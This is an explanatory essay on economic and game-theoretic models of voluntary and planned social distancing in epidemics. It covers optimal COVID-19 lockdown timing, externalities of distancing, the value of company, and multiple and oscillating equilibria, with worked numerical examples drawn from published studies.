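Alvarez, Argente and Lippi (2020), in *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown*, calculated the best lockdown policy for a planner who can lock down up to 70% of the population. People in lockdown produce nothing but still have some contacts, so locking down everyone would cut transmission to a quarter of its normal level. In their model, the disease kills 1% of those infected when cases are few and 3% when 40% of the population is infected at once. The planner values a life at 20 years of GDP per head, or about $1.3 million, and expects a vaccine and a cure after a year and a half on average.

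The epidemic in their benchmark starts with 1% of people infected, and the planner does nothing for two weeks. By then, at the model's rate of growth, between 6% and 7% are infected. The lockdown then expands quickly to 60% of the population. Changing the assumptions changes the result considerably:

| Assumption | Best lockdown |
| --- | --- |
| Benchmark | Starts after two weeks and ends after about four months |
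| Life valued at 10 years of GDP per head | Less strict and over in about 50 days |
| Life valued at 30 years of GDP per head | Starts slightly earlier and lasts just over six months |
| Life valued at 140 years of GDP per head | Starts almost at once and stays at the maximum for about ten months |
| Disease spreads half as fast | Starts much later and lasts about two and a half months |
| Fatality rate stays at 1% however many are infected | Essentially none |

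The last row shows that much of the case for lockdown in this model depends on keeping hospitals from filling up. That benefit is distant when infection is rare, and the planner locks no one down when prevalence is close to zero.

In the review, McAdams explains that if the planner locked people down while infection was extremely rare, the virus would "come roaring back" afterwards, with the population as susceptible as before. A rough calculation with the benchmark numbers supports this. The uncontrolled epidemic costs the equivalent of 38% of a year's GDP, or nearly $25,000 per person, so postponing it by a day is worth about $50. Locking down 10% of people for one early day costs about $18 per person and postpones the epidemic by about a seventh of a day, which is worth $7. If a life is worth seven times as much, the same delay is worth about $46, which is more than the lockdown costs,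 so it is better to start at once. The calculation is rough because it ignores what a later lockdown would save.

The planner waits because people in lockdown give up their own output, so the delay is not evidence that early distancing harms others. In the model, a person's output does not depend on how many others are out, so distancing has no economic spillover and helps others from the first day. Whether distancing harms others is a separate question from whether it is worth everything people give up for it, and most planner models address only the second. A planner who also counted the value of company would see a larger loss from early distancing, because each cancelled meeting deprives two people of company.

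Rowthorn and Maciejowski also found that a planner should wait. Their lockdown lasts 5.3 weeks and, as McAdams quotes them, begins to work only after millions of people have caught the disease. The exact start date is sensitive to the details. For example, it changed between versions of a paper by Alvarez and colleagues. In a version quoted in the review, the lockdown starts after four weeks and covers 45% of the population after eight. In the published version, *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lock-down, Testing, and Tracing* (2021), it starts "a few weeks after the outbreak" and covers almost 50% after a month.

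Planners in other models start distancing earlier. Bethune and Korinek find that a planner who cannot identify infected people does best never to let infection become common, though only by a small margin. If the planner counted only the output lost through deaths, it might be better to let the disease spread. McAdams notes that Bethune and Korinek's planner also waits, but only until prevalence reaches a very low threshold.

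Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2021), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, find that the best policy imposes distancing immediately and keeps it for a long time. The policy is not very strict, and the number of people each infected person infects never falls far below one. The expected cost of COVID-19 per person in the United States is $8,100 under this policy, compared with $12,700 when people choose for themselves how much to distance, because the policy accepts more distancing in exchange for fewer deaths. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, the distancing lasts until a treatment arrives, if one does.

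Much of the disagreement about when to start distancing comes from two assumptions. The first is how much people lose from a little distancing. Alvarez and colleagues assume the same loss for every person in lockdown, whereas Bethune and Korinek assume that people first give up the activities they value least, so a small reduction does almost no harm. A planner has little reason to wait if a little distancing is nearly harmless. The second assumption is how long distancing continues. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, immediate distancing is worthwhile as part of a continuing policy, and it would be much less valuable if the government abandoned it after a month.

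### Isolating the few who are infected

All these calculations change if infected people know they are infected. In the example, a person with a one in 10,000 chance of being infected gives others $1.50 a day of protection by staying home. A person who is certainly infected gives them 0.3 × $50,000, or $15,000 a day, and still deprives them of only $10 of company. So from the very first infection, the health spillover of isolating a known case is larger than the economic spillover.

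Isolating infected people early is also cheap. If a day at home costs each person $100, isolating the 100 infected people in the city costs $10,000 a day, while keeping the whole city at home costs $100 million. In Bethune and Korinek's model, a planner who can identify infected people responds to a mild disease without lasting immunity by isolating them strictly while they are few, which drives the disease out. Once prevalence passes about 15%, the planner only tries to blunt the epidemic. For a severe disease, the planner always keeps restrictions tight enough for infections to fall.

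Some infected people would isolate without an order. In the review, McAdams supposes that people are willing to pay an amount *B* to avoid infecting someone else. Early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone they meet is susceptible, people who know they are infected isolate if *B* is greater than the daily cost of isolation divided by β. If isolation costs $100 a day, *B* has to exceed only about $333, less than 1% of the harm that an infection does to its victim. If they do isolate, the outbreak dies out with few cases. Someone who has only a one in 10,000 chance of being infected would need a *B* of more than $3 million to stay home for the same reason.

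With R₀ = 3, infected people have to cut their contacts by more than two thirds on average to stop the spread. Bethune and Korinek put the share of COVID-19 infections without symptoms at around half. If those people spread the disease as easily as the others and never learned they were infected, each infection would still lead to 1.5 more on average, even if everyone with symptoms isolated completely from the start. The SARS outbreak of 2003 ended after about 8,000 infections, largely because that virus rarely spread before severe symptoms had put people in hospital. Isolating people early in a COVID-19 infection required tests and contact tracing.

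General distancing can be useful early on even when it only delays the epidemic. Bethune and Korinek recommend restricting everyone temporarily to buy time for setting up testing, tracing and isolation, which could let the authorities contain an epidemic that they otherwise could not. Alvarez and colleagues likewise find that testing, tracing and quarantine complement a lockdown. However, Acemoglu and colleagues, quoted in the review, found that more testing can either raise or lower infections, because it also makes people less cautious.

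### What the claim covers

McAdams's statement that distancing has negative externalities very early on covers what people gain and lose at that moment, not the infections that distancing prevents or postpones. It applies to people who have not been infected, in a population where nobody without symptoms knows whether they are carrying the disease. In the example, these people lose $8.50 for each day that everyone else stays home at a prevalence of 0.01%. Whether they are better off a year later depends on how long the distancing lasts, how many cases remain when it ends, and whether a vaccine, more hospital beds or a testing system arrives before the next wave.

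## When other people's distancing weakens one's own reason to distance

Most economic models of distancing ignore the value of other people's company, so a walk in the park is worth the same whether the park is full or empty. McAdams traces this standard approach to the economists Geoffard and Philipson, who in 1996 made a person's daily well-being depend only on their own health and activity. Infection, by contrast, requires another person to be present.

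This is the case in which *a*₂ is zero in the notation of *Nash SIR*. The threshold *a*₂*N*, above which distancing helps others and is a strategic substitute, is then also zero. So whenever somebody is infectious, one person's distancing cannot harm others and can only weaken their reason to distance.

If people don't know whether they are infected, other people's distancing immediately weakens one's own reason to distance, because some of those who stay home would have been infectious. If people do know, a healthy person who stays home reduces others' risk only later, by not catching the disease and passing it on.

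### Taking care once infection is common enough

The simplest version of the model, which McAdams works through in the review, has susceptible people who can take care at a cost of *c* per day. Care prevents infection completely. People who are infected know it and have no selfish reason to take care. Everyone puts the harm of infection at a fixed amount *H* and looks only at today's risk. Without care, a susceptible person's expected harm per day is β*IH*, so taking care is worthwhile when

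$$I > \frac{c}{\beta H}$$

If care costs $150 a day for the disease from the previous section, with β = 0.3 per day, infections that last ten days and a harm of $50,000, the threshold is 1%. Nobody takes care below it, so the epidemic grows as in the plain SIR model.

At 1%, prevalence stops rising. If every susceptible person took care, prevalence would fall below 1% and care would no longer be worthwhile. If too few did, it would rise above 1% and everyone would want to take care. In the only stable outcome, just enough people take care that each infected person infects one other on average. A share 1/(*R*₀*S*) of susceptible people then take no care. With *R*₀ = 3 and 90% of the population still susceptible, that share is 37%, so the other 63% take care.

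The number of people who need to take care falls as the epidemic leaves fewer people susceptible. When half the population is susceptible, only a third of those susceptible people need to take care, and when a third of the population is susceptible, nobody does. This is the herd immunity threshold, after which infections decline even though everyone has gone back to normal.

The middle phase, which McAdams calls "epidemic limbo", can last a long time. At a prevalence of 1%, 0.1% of the population recovers each day and the same share catches the disease, so it takes about 650 days to reach herd immunity. In the end about 74% of people have been infected, compared with 94% if nobody had taken care. If taking care were half as burdensome, prevalence would level off at 0.5% and the phase would last about twice as long.

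The plateau also shows how strongly people's precautions replace each other. Suppose that 20% of susceptible people always take care because they like staying home. When 63% are needed to hold prevalence at 1%, only 43% have to come from everyone else, and prevalence is no lower as a result. Those who always take care reduce prevalence only near the end, when fewer than 20% are needed.

Substitution can reverse the usual advice about precautions. McAdams describes a model by Salanié and Treich in which people can stay home, which protects others, or be vigilant when they go out, which protects only themselves. In this model, a government can make people better off by taxing vigilance, because they then stay home more.

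### What changes when people look ahead

A fixed *H* leads people to make expensive mistakes. Someone who took care for all 650 days would spend almost $98,000 to avoid a loss of $50,000. The average person in the example loses about $69,000 from care and illness combined, compared with about $47,000 if nobody took care. People who looked ahead would notice that most of them would catch the disease anyway.

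For such people, *H* is $50,000 minus a susceptible person's remaining expected losses. In the middle phase, susceptible people are indifferent between paying $150 a day for care and taking an infection risk with an expected loss of $150, so they lose $150 a day either way. Each passing day reduces their remaining losses by that amount, which makes staying healthy more valuable and raises *H* by $150. As *H* rises, people are willing to take care at a lower prevalence, so prevalence falls during the middle phase. McAdams points out that a 2020 paper by Toxvaerd wrongly described it as constant, though Toxvaerd's other main findings still hold.

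The epidemic is very different when people in the example have foresight. Nobody takes care until about 8% of the population is infected, because at that point catching the disease is only about $6,000 worse than staying susceptible. Over about the next 220 days, prevalence falls to 1.3% and *H* rises to almost $39,000. Care ends just after the population reaches herd immunity, and about 75% of people catch the disease. The average loss is about $44,800, which is less than 5% below the loss with no care.

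Distancing today is a substitute for other people's distancing on the same day, but when people look ahead, it can also be a complement to other people's distancing later, as in the model by Velasco and colleagues.

### Waiting for a vaccine or a cure

An expected vaccine and an expected cure have opposite effects on caution, because *H* peaks just before a perfect vaccine arrives and falls sharply just before a perfect cure. On the last day before the vaccine, *H* is close to the full $50,000, and people in the example take care if more than 1% are infected. On the last day before the cure, infection means only one day of illness, valued at about $5,000, so they take care only if more than 10% are infected. If 5% were infected, everyone would take care the day before the vaccine, but nobody would the day before the cure.

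Existing medicines can also weaken caution. A treatment that halves the harm of infection doubles the prevalence people tolerate. McAdams cites work showing that an imperfect vaccine can increase infections, because vaccinated people go out more.

Olson and Reluga show that when nobody recovers from a disease, distancing is of much use only if a vaccine comes neither too soon nor too late. In their example, 20 people in a town of 10,000 are infected, and infections initially double every week. An infection costs $1,000, and complete isolation costs $10 a week. Isolating for 100 weeks would cost as much as the infection, and distancing does little good if the vaccine takes longer than that.

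Their equations give these equilibria for different waiting times:

| Vaccine arrives after | What people do |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 3 weeks | Carry on as normal |
| 50 weeks | Carry on for nearly 4 weeks, until 2.7% are infected, then isolate |
| 90 weeks | Carry on for nearly 6 weeks, until about 9% are infected, then isolate |

With a 50-week wait, the average loss is a little under $480, compared with almost $1,000 if nobody isolates. With a 90-week wait it is about $860.

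Olson and Reluga also find that nobody free-rides in this game. If everyone chooses a date to start isolating, the best date for each person is also the best date for the whole town. If the others started slightly earlier than I did, I would gain almost nothing, because I would be exposed only for the short time before I isolated too. So although distancing never harms others in the standard model, a little more of it does not always help them. The result assumes that isolation is complete and that infection risk never falls, and they do not expect their results to carry over fully to diseases from which people recover.

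### How little voluntary distancing saves

The small saving in the example with foresight is typical. Reluga (2010), in *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic*, calculated equilibria of an SIR epidemic in which people decide how much to spend each day on avoiding infection, and each extra dollar buys less protection than the last. In equilibrium, people start distancing only when the epidemic is well under way and stop before it is over. If a vaccine is due soon enough, they keep distancing until it arrives, and the sooner it is due, the earlier they start.

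Without a vaccine, distancing never saves more than 30% of the cost of an infection per person, and it saves the most when *R*₀ is around 2. In the SIR model with *R*₀ = 2, 80% of people catch the disease in an uncontrolled epidemic, but herd immunity requires only 50%. Even free and perfect distancing could spare only the 30% in between, unless everyone kept it up until the virus was gone. The possible savings are smaller for much less infectious diseases, because few people catch them even without distancing, and for much more infectious ones, because nearly everyone has to catch them to reach herd immunity.

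That 30% is the upper limit on what any temporary distancing can do, not a measure of how much people lose by acting selfishly. Reluga's preliminary calculations suggest that the equilibrium is close to the best collective strategy when *R*₀ is large, and differs from it significantly only in a narrow range of *R*₀. Both comparisons leave out eliminating the virus, which selfish people would not achieve because they would relax as cases became rare.

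### A formula for voluntary distancing

Reluga had to calculate the equilibria numerically. Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nash epidemics*, found an exact solution by assuming that people never learn whether they are infected or immune, and that the cost of distancing rises with the square of the cut in activity. They also assume that any vaccine is far off. Let *k* be the number of people an infected person would infect at current levels of activity if everyone were susceptible. In equilibrium

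$$k = R_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\, s_f\, i$$

where *i* is prevalence, α the cost of an infection relative to the cost of distancing, and *s*_f the share of people who never catch the disease. (This α is unrelated to the one in *Nash SIR*.) The cut in activity is proportional to prevalence throughout the epidemic. People respond even to a small risk, because the first small cuts cost almost nothing.

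Nothing else in the formula changes over time, because the changes in the chance of still being susceptible and in the harm of infection cancel out. Suppose that 20% of people will never catch the disease. When 80% are still susceptible, each of them has a one in four chance of escaping, so the expected harm of being infected now is a quarter of α. When 40% are susceptible, each has a one in two chance of escaping, so the expected harm is half of α. Multiplying the harm by the chance of being susceptible gives a fifth of α both times.

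How much people distance depends on how harmful infection is. For *R*₀ = 4 and an infection that lasts ten days, the formula implies that infection must be about as bad as 37 days of complete isolation before distancing lowers the peak much, and about as bad as 87 days before it greatly reduces total infections. Once infection is very harmful, doubling the harm halves the peak.

Even then, the burden of distancing offsets much of the benefit of fewer infections. For *R*₀ = 4 and an extremely harmful infection, distancing reduces the share of people who catch the disease from 98% to 75%. But each person's burden from distancing is equivalent to 20% of the harm of an infection, so the total loss only falls from 98% to 95%. For *R*₀ = 2, the total loss falls from 80% to 58%, which agrees with Reluga's finding that voluntary distancing does the most good for moderately infectious diseases.

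Olson and Reluga call the assumptions about cost "mathematically convenient but conceptually debatable". Under these assumptions, people who have recovered still incur the cost of protection they no longer need, which makes sense only if most infections go unnoticed. Schnyder and colleagues give HIV as an example of a disease that people can carry for a long time before it seriously harms them.

In the formula above, only the susceptible person's behaviour affects the risk of infection when two people meet. *Self-organized social distancing during epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2025) includes the infected person's behaviour as well. Distancing is still proportional to prevalence, but it is weaker because the susceptible person controls only part of the risk. If both people's behaviour matters equally, an infection has to be twice as harmful to produce the same response. If only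 the infected person's behaviour matters, nobody distances.

With *R*₀ = 4 and both people's behaviour equally important, the extended formula no longer describes an equilibrium once infection is harmful enough, because people could do better by behaving differently. Schnyder and colleagues do not know what people would do instead.

### Hidden infections and unknown severity

People distance in response to infections they know about or can estimate, and that information can be out of date or wrong. *Learning contact policies for SEIR epidemics on networks* (Wang, 2026) adds an incubation period during which infected people cannot yet infect others. A longer incubation period leaves *R*₀ unchanged but delays precautions, which can lead to weaker distancing and a larger outbreak. In the model, people's caution depends on how many of their contacts are already infectious, and with a longer incubation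 period, more people are infected before that number rises. People who are incubating the disease have no selfish reason to be careful, because they can no longer avoid it.

Marlats, Ménager and Baril-Tremblay (2026), in *The social value of information in times of epidemics*, study people who do not know how severe the epidemic is. As in the simplest model, these people respond only to today's risk. When they do know that the epidemic is severe enough, they distance so much at the start that prevalence falls from the first day onward. They relax gradually, and by the time they stop distancing, the population has reached herd immunity.

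If people wrongly believe that the epidemic is severe, there can be a second wave. They distance a lot at first and return to normal when they think enough people are immune. But fewer people have caught the disease than they believe, both because the epidemic was milder than they thought and because they distanced so much, so infections rise again.

In a simulation based on COVID-19, either about 3% or about 17% of people are infected at the start. If the true figure is 3% and people know it, prevalence falls throughout. If they instead think there is a 75% chance that it is 17%, a second wave begins after about 70 days.

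In these simulations, telling people the truth about an epidemic's severity can increase deaths. When a vaccine arrives after 100 days, announcing that the epidemic is mild increases deaths because people become less careful before they can be vaccinated. When it takes 500 days, announcing that the epidemic is severe increases deaths because people distance more at the start but relax too much later. But a policy of telling the truth always leaves people better off on average, judged before anyone knows whether the epidemic is mild or severe and counting the burden of distancing as well as illness.

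### One predictable course

In all of these models, distancing costs a person the same however many others are out. They differ in the shape of that cost and in how firmly they establish that there is only one equilibrium:

| Model | Cost of distancing | Only one equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reluga | Own daily spending, which buys less and less protection | Conjecture supported by calculations |
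| Schnyder and colleagues, only susceptible people's behaviour matters | Square of own cut in activity | Yes, if a vaccine is far off |
| Schnyder and colleagues, infected people's behaviour also matters | Square of own cut in activity | Unknown for some diseases |
| Olson and Reluga | Own spending, in proportion to protection | Yes |
| Marlats and colleagues | In proportion to own isolation | Yes, if everyone behaves alike |
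| Wang | Rises without limit as own contacts approach zero | Yes, under an extra mathematical condition |

The main advantage of leaving the value of company out of a model is that the model has a single equilibrium. If people become more careful than expected, infections fall and others relax, which brings the epidemic back towards its original course. A researcher can ask what a vaccine or a less harmful infection would change without explaining why people settled on one course rather than another. Schnyder and colleagues note that there may be several equilibria if what people lose by distancing depends on how active others are.

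Because these models assume that the economic spillover is zero, they cannot show whether early distancing harms others. They also imply that a government should always discourage activity. Farboodi and colleagues, whom McAdams quotes, defend the assumption with the examples of going to a restaurant, for a walk and to the office. The assumption fits walks well, but many people go to restaurants and offices to be with others.

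Leaving out the value of company also affects predictions about how much people distance. Suppose people in one town, the walkers, value going out at 3 even if nobody else is there, while for people in another, the café-goers, 2 of the 3 come from company, as in the earlier example. Early in the epidemic, both towns start distancing when the expected infection harm *X* reaches 3. When *X* reaches 4, the walkers keep 75% of their contacts and the café-goers keep 50%. At 7, the walkers keep 43% and the café-goers 20%. Distancing is a strategic substitute in both towns, but more weakly among the café-goers, because the people who stay home make going out less enjoyable as well as safer. Someone who knew only when distancing began could not tell the towns apart, and the standard model would underestimate how far the café-goers cut their contacts.

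## When other people's distancing removes one's own reason to go out

Even the café-goers in the last example had a reason to relax when others distanced, because some of the people who stayed home would have been infectious. That reason disappears if people know whether they are infected and the infected go out anyway. The people who stay home are then healthy and would not have infected anybody that day, so going out is as risky as before but offers less company.

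When other people's distancing removes one's own reason to go out, staying home is a strategic complement. It also harms everyone who is still out that day, and protects others only later. Both effects keep the same sign as the infection spreads, but prevalence determines whether the complementarity can affect anybody's choice.

### Three ranges of infection

In the review, McAdams adds company to the simplest model of voluntary distancing, in which healthy people decide each day whether to isolate and put the harm of infection at a fixed amount *H*. Let *A* be the share of the whole population that is out. A day in isolation costs a healthy person

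$$c(A) = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 A$$

where α₁ is the value of going out alone and α₂ is the value of everybody else's company. These correspond to *a*₁ and *a*₂ in *Nash SIR*. Someone who goes out expects a harm of β*IH* from infection, however many other healthy people are out, so isolating is the better choice when

$$\beta I H > \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 A$$

The right-hand side is α₁ if nobody else is out and α₁ + α₂ if everybody is, which gives two threshold levels of prevalence:

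$$\underline{I} = \frac{\alpha_1}{\beta H} \qquad\qquad \overline{I} = \frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}{\beta H}$$

When prevalence is below the lower threshold, going out is worthwhile even if everyone else stays home, so it is a dominant strategy. Above the upper threshold, going out is not worth the risk even if everyone else does, so isolating is dominant. Between the thresholds, each person does best by doing what everyone else does, so everyone going out and everyone staying home are both equilibria at the same prevalence.

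Let α₁ be 0.2 and α₂ be 0.8, so that a day out in a full town is worth 1, and let β*H* be 10. The thresholds are then 2% and 10%. With 6% infected, going out carries an expected harm of 0.6. A healthy person gains 0.4 by going out if everybody else does, and loses 0.4 by going out alone. The two choices are equally good when exactly half the population is out. This tipping point rises with prevalence:

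| Share infected | Expected harm of going out | Share of others who must be out to make it worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.2 | None |
| 4% | 0.4 | More than 25% |
| 6% | 0.6 | More than 50% |
| 8% | 0.8 | More than 75% |
| 10% | 1.0 | Everyone, and then it is only just worthwhile |

An outcome exactly at the tipping point is also an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If a few more people stay home, everyone else wants to stay home too, and the reverse happens if a few more go out.

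The lower threshold is approximate because *A* includes infected and recovered people, who go out whatever the healthy do. A healthy person who goes out while all other healthy people isolate therefore still finds this group outside. At the start of an epidemic, this raises the threshold only slightly, from 2% to about 2.2%. Once 30% of the population has recovered, the threshold is almost 5%.

### Sudden withdrawal and slow return

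Suppose *R*₀ is 3 and infections last ten days. If people keep going out as long as doing so is an equilibrium, the epidemic grows unchecked until 10% are infected. By then, about 84% have never been infected and 6% have recovered.

If people did not value company, the epidemic would then enter its limbo phase, with about 60% of healthy people staying home, which would hold prevalence at 10%. Because people do value company, this phase cannot last. When 60% of the healthy stay home, only about half the population is out, and the value of going out falls from 1 to about 0.6. The expected harm of going out is still 1, so the other 40% stay home too. New infections drop from about 2.5% of the population a day to none, and prevalence then halves each week.

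No one has to organise this withdrawal. Above 10%, going out is no longer an equilibrium, and when some people stay home, the others do too. McAdams gives the example of entrepreneurs who share an office space. Each has a strong incentive to come in while the others do, because ideas come up in chance encounters, but no longer has one when most of the others work from home.

The day after people withdraw, prevalence is already below 10%, and everybody going out is an equilibrium again. Everybody staying home is also an equilibrium, because a healthy person who goes out alone finds only the infected and recovered outside. They are about 16% of the population, which makes the outing worth about 0.33. This exceeds the expected harm only once prevalence has fallen below 3.3%, which takes about eleven days. People who withdrew at 10% may therefore return at any prevalence between 10% and 3.3%,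 depending on what they expect of one another.

Their expectations also determine the course of the infection. If everyone went back out as soon as it was worthwhile for them to do so together, prevalence would stay close to 10%. If they waited until it was worthwhile even for someone going out alone, prevalence would fall to 3.3%, then climb back to 10% about eight days after everyone returned and cause another withdrawal. That withdrawal could last only about nine days, because more people would have recovered by then and would be company for the first healthy people to return.

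In the extreme case, α₁ = 0, going out has no value except company, as with a dance or a meeting. When prevalence reaches the upper threshold, each healthy person is indifferent as long as all the others are out, so if one stays home, the rest will too. McAdams concludes that everybody staying home then remains an equilibrium as long as any virus is circulating, and a planner might have to pay some people to go out first. In a city of a million people with 10% infected, it would take almost four months for the infections to fall to one. McAdams's conclusion is exact only if infected and recovered people offer no company. If they do, and α₂ is 1 so that the upper threshold is still 10%, healthy people start to go out even if other healthy people stay home when prevalence falls below about 1.6%, after 18 or 19 days.

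People may also be slow to return for a reason unrelated to company. *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses* (Dasaratha, 2022) models a population with a high-risk and a low-risk group, in which people do not know whether they are infected until they recover. If high-risk people stop going out altogether, they return only when prevalence among the low-risk group is lower than it was when they left, because someone who has stayed home for weeks without falling ill can be almost sure of still being susceptible, and so has more to lose by going out than before. In Dasaratha's example, they leave when infected low-risk people make up about 20% of the population and return at about 17%. This gap is much smaller than the one company can create, but it doesn't depend on what people expect others to do.

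### Why the problem disappears when carriers stay home too

*Nash SIR* includes the value of other people's company, but it has no coordination problem at any given moment because carriers in the model don't know they are infected and take the same precautions as everyone else.

With the same values and a prevalence of 5%, going out among everybody else has an expected harm of 0.5 in both models. If everyone else stays home, a person who goes out in the review's model gets 0.2 from the outing and still bears the expected harm of 0.5. In *Nash SIR*, with fully effective distancing, the same person gets 0.2 and bears no harm, so everyone staying home is not an equilibrium.

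Real diseases may lie between the two. Suppose that a share φ of the risk comes from people who go out whatever others do, and the rest from carriers who stay home when everyone else does. Going out alone then has an expected harm of φβ*IH*. Staying home together is an equilibrium if this is larger than α₁, and going out together is an equilibrium if β*IH* is smaller than α₁ + α₂. Both can be true at once only if

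$$\varphi > \frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}$$

In the example, φ must be above 20%, or above 40% at a prevalence of 5%. When company accounts for more of the value of going out, it takes fewer reckless or unavoidable carriers to create the coordination problem.

Below that share, company still makes people respond more strongly to infection. Dasaratha shows this in a model in which people choose how active to be, rather than whether to go out at all. A person with activity *q* in a population with average activity *Q* gets

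$$q - aq^2 + b\,qQ$$

less the expected harm from infection. The coefficient *b* is positive if activity is more attractive when others are active. It must be smaller than 2*a*, which means that, infection aside, each person responds less than one for one to a change in everyone else's activity. This is enough to rule out several equilibria.

Let 2*a* be 1, and let *h* stand for the danger of infection, which is the cost of an infection times the transmission rate, adjusted for how many people are infected and how many still susceptible. Early in an epidemic, activity in equilibrium is

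$$q = \frac{1}{1-b+h}$$

A danger of 0.5 reduces activity by a third if *b* is zero, but by half if *b* is 0.5, because each person who cuts back then makes activity less rewarding for the others.

The stronger response can undo the benefit of a lower transmission rate. Dasaratha finds that lowering the rate increases new infections once the danger exceeds a certain level, because people become active enough to more than offset the reduction. Early in the epidemic that level is *h* = 1 − *b*, so it is lower when the value of going out depends more on other people being out. With a danger of 0.75, making the virus 10% less transmissible reduces new infections by about 2% if *b* is zero and increases them by about 2% if *b* is 0.5.

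Dasaratha applies the term "complements" only to the economic benefits of activity. In that last example, distancing overall is still a strategic substitute, because other people's distancing reduces the risk of infection more than it reduces the value of company. So a larger behavioural response doesn't prove that distancing is a complement on balance.

### Several steady levels of infection

All of the review's calculations with company take the harm of infection as fixed. McAdams and colleagues dropped this assumption in their paper on social activity, which appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2023. They had in mind a disease like untreatable tuberculosis, from which people don't recover. In the basic version of their model nobody dies of it either. People die of other causes at rate *r*, and healthy newborns replace them, so prevalence can fall even though no one recovers.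 If a share *a*_S of the healthy go out, and the infected always do, prevalence changes according to

$$I' = \beta a_S S I - rI$$

With everybody out, it rises towards 1 − *r*/β. Infected people suffer a loss of *d* per unit of time for the rest of their lives, so *d* measures the severity of the disease. Healthy people go out if

$$b_1 + b_2A > \beta I H$$

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ play the same roles as α₁ and α₂. This is the same comparison as before, but *H* is now the difference between a healthy and an infected person's prospects for life. It depends on the whole future course of the epidemic and on how much company people expect to have.

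Suppose first that company is worth nothing, so that *b*₂ is zero, and that the disease is severe enough to keep some people home. In the only equilibrium epidemic, everybody then goes out until prevalence reaches

$$I^* = \frac{b_1 r}{\beta(d-b_1)}$$

and it stays there for good. With β = 1, *r* = 0.1, *b*₁ = 3 and *d* = 12, it levels off at 3.3%. Healthy people are then indifferent between going out and staying home at every moment, so over a lifetime they are no better off than if they never went out.

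When company has value, the same disease can settle at different levels. In their first numerical example, β is 1, *r* is 0.05, going out alone is worth 0.2 and company adds up to 0.1. Two severity thresholds, at about 0.274 and 0.316, separate the possible outcomes. Their formulas give these steady levels of infection for a disease in each range:

| Severity *d* | Steady equilibria |
| --- | --- |
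| 0.25 | 95% infected, with everybody out |
| 0.30 | 13%, 77% or 95% infected, with some healthy people at home except at 95% |
| 0.33 | 9% infected, with some healthy people at home |

The disease with severity 0.30 can settle at 13% or 95% infected because, as in *Nash SIR*, avoiding infection is worth less to people who will probably catch the disease later anyway. When 95% are infected, avoiding infection is worth only 0.3. Going out is also worth the full 0.3, because everyone is out, and the risk is just small enough to accept. When 13% are infected, a healthy person can stay healthy for life by staying home, so avoiding infection is worth about 1.6, more than five times as much.

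Outside the narrow range between the thresholds, there is only one steady equilibrium. Even then, McAdams and colleagues show that a severe disease need not follow the predictable course it takes in models without company, because infection may never settle at a steady level.

### Going out together and staying home together

In what they call an oscillating equilibrium, all healthy people go out for a while and then all stay home for a while, again and again. Prevalence rises while they are out and falls while they are home. Two conditions must hold for this to be an equilibrium:

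$$b_1 + b_2 \ge \beta I H \;\text{ whenever everyone is out} \qquad b_1 + b_2I \le \beta I H \;\text{ whenever the healthy are home}$$

The expected harm of going out must stay in the range where people want to do what others are doing. This range is the same as in the review's example, but *H* now varies along the way.

If company is worth 5 in the example where prevalence levelled off at 3.3%, the formulas for the steady equilibrium give a prevalence of 4.5%, with about one healthy person in ten out at any time. Including the infected, less than 15% of the population is out, so a healthy person gets about 3.7 from going out, which equals the expected harm.

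If healthy people are out for the same tenth of the time, but all at once in short and frequent bursts, infection stays close to 4.5%, because infected people meet as many healthy people on average as before. But anyone who goes out during a burst finds the whole population out, so an outing is worth 8 instead of 3.7. The expected harm from an outing is now about 3.9. Healthy people therefore want to go out when everyone does, because the harm is less than 8, and to stay home when other healthy people do, because the harm is more than the 3.2 that an outing is worth when only the infected are out.

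McAdams and colleagues prove that whenever a steady equilibrium has some healthy people staying home, there are oscillating equilibria that are better for everybody. Healthy people gain because they get more company for the same risk. Infected people always go out, and oscillation alone doesn't change how much company they get on average, so they gain only if there is slightly more activity and slightly more infection than in the steady state. Some equilibria with very short bursts have less infection than the steady one, and the best of these for newborns has the lowest infection of all, with a prevalence of about 3.6% in the example.

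McAdams and colleagues show that a new epidemic can lead into any of these oscillations. Everybody goes out until prevalence first reaches the lowest point of the cycle, and the cycle begins there. In their basic model, an epidemic that will settle down and one that will oscillate are identical at first, so nobody could tell them apart using data from the initial outbreak. When the disease also kills people, this simple transition is not always possible, because few have died by the time prevalence first reaches that low point. An equilibrium still exists, but its middle phase can be more complicated.

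### How much better the oscillations are

The advantage of coordination over a steady equilibrium can be small. In the example, a newborn's expected lifetime benefit from going out, net of the harm of infection, is zero in the steady equilibrium, at most 5 with very short bursts, and 80 without the disease. Coordination therefore recovers at most about 6% of the benefit lost to the disease.

The formula for the maximum, *b*₂/β, shows why. It equals the value of everyone's company for a time 1/β, which is how long an infected person would take to infect one other if everybody else were healthy and out. At ten infections a year, the best short-burst equilibrium is worth about five weeks of full company over a lifetime. Longer swings are harder to analyse, and McAdams and colleagues could only compute them numerically.

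The difference in infection can be much larger than the difference in welfare. In another of their examples, with *b*₁ = 5.8, *b*₂ = 11, *d* = 12 and *r* = 0.1, the only steady equilibrium has everybody going out and 90% of people infected, but there are also oscillating equilibria with short bursts in which only about 20% are infected in the long run. McAdams and colleagues therefore warn that predictions can be badly wrong if they ignore the benefit of company or assume that epidemics settle into a steady state.

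But in this case fewer infections don't make people better off. By the formulas, a newborn's expected lifetime benefit is 60 when 90% of people are infected and 11 when 20% are. Going out when everybody else does is worth 16.8 per unit of time and the disease takes away only 12, so infected people who live normally do better than healthy people who spend most of their time at home. The proof that oscillations are better doesn't apply here, because it covers steady equilibria in which some people stay home, and in the equilibrium with 90% infected nobody does. People in the low-infection cycle would all gain by abandoning it together.

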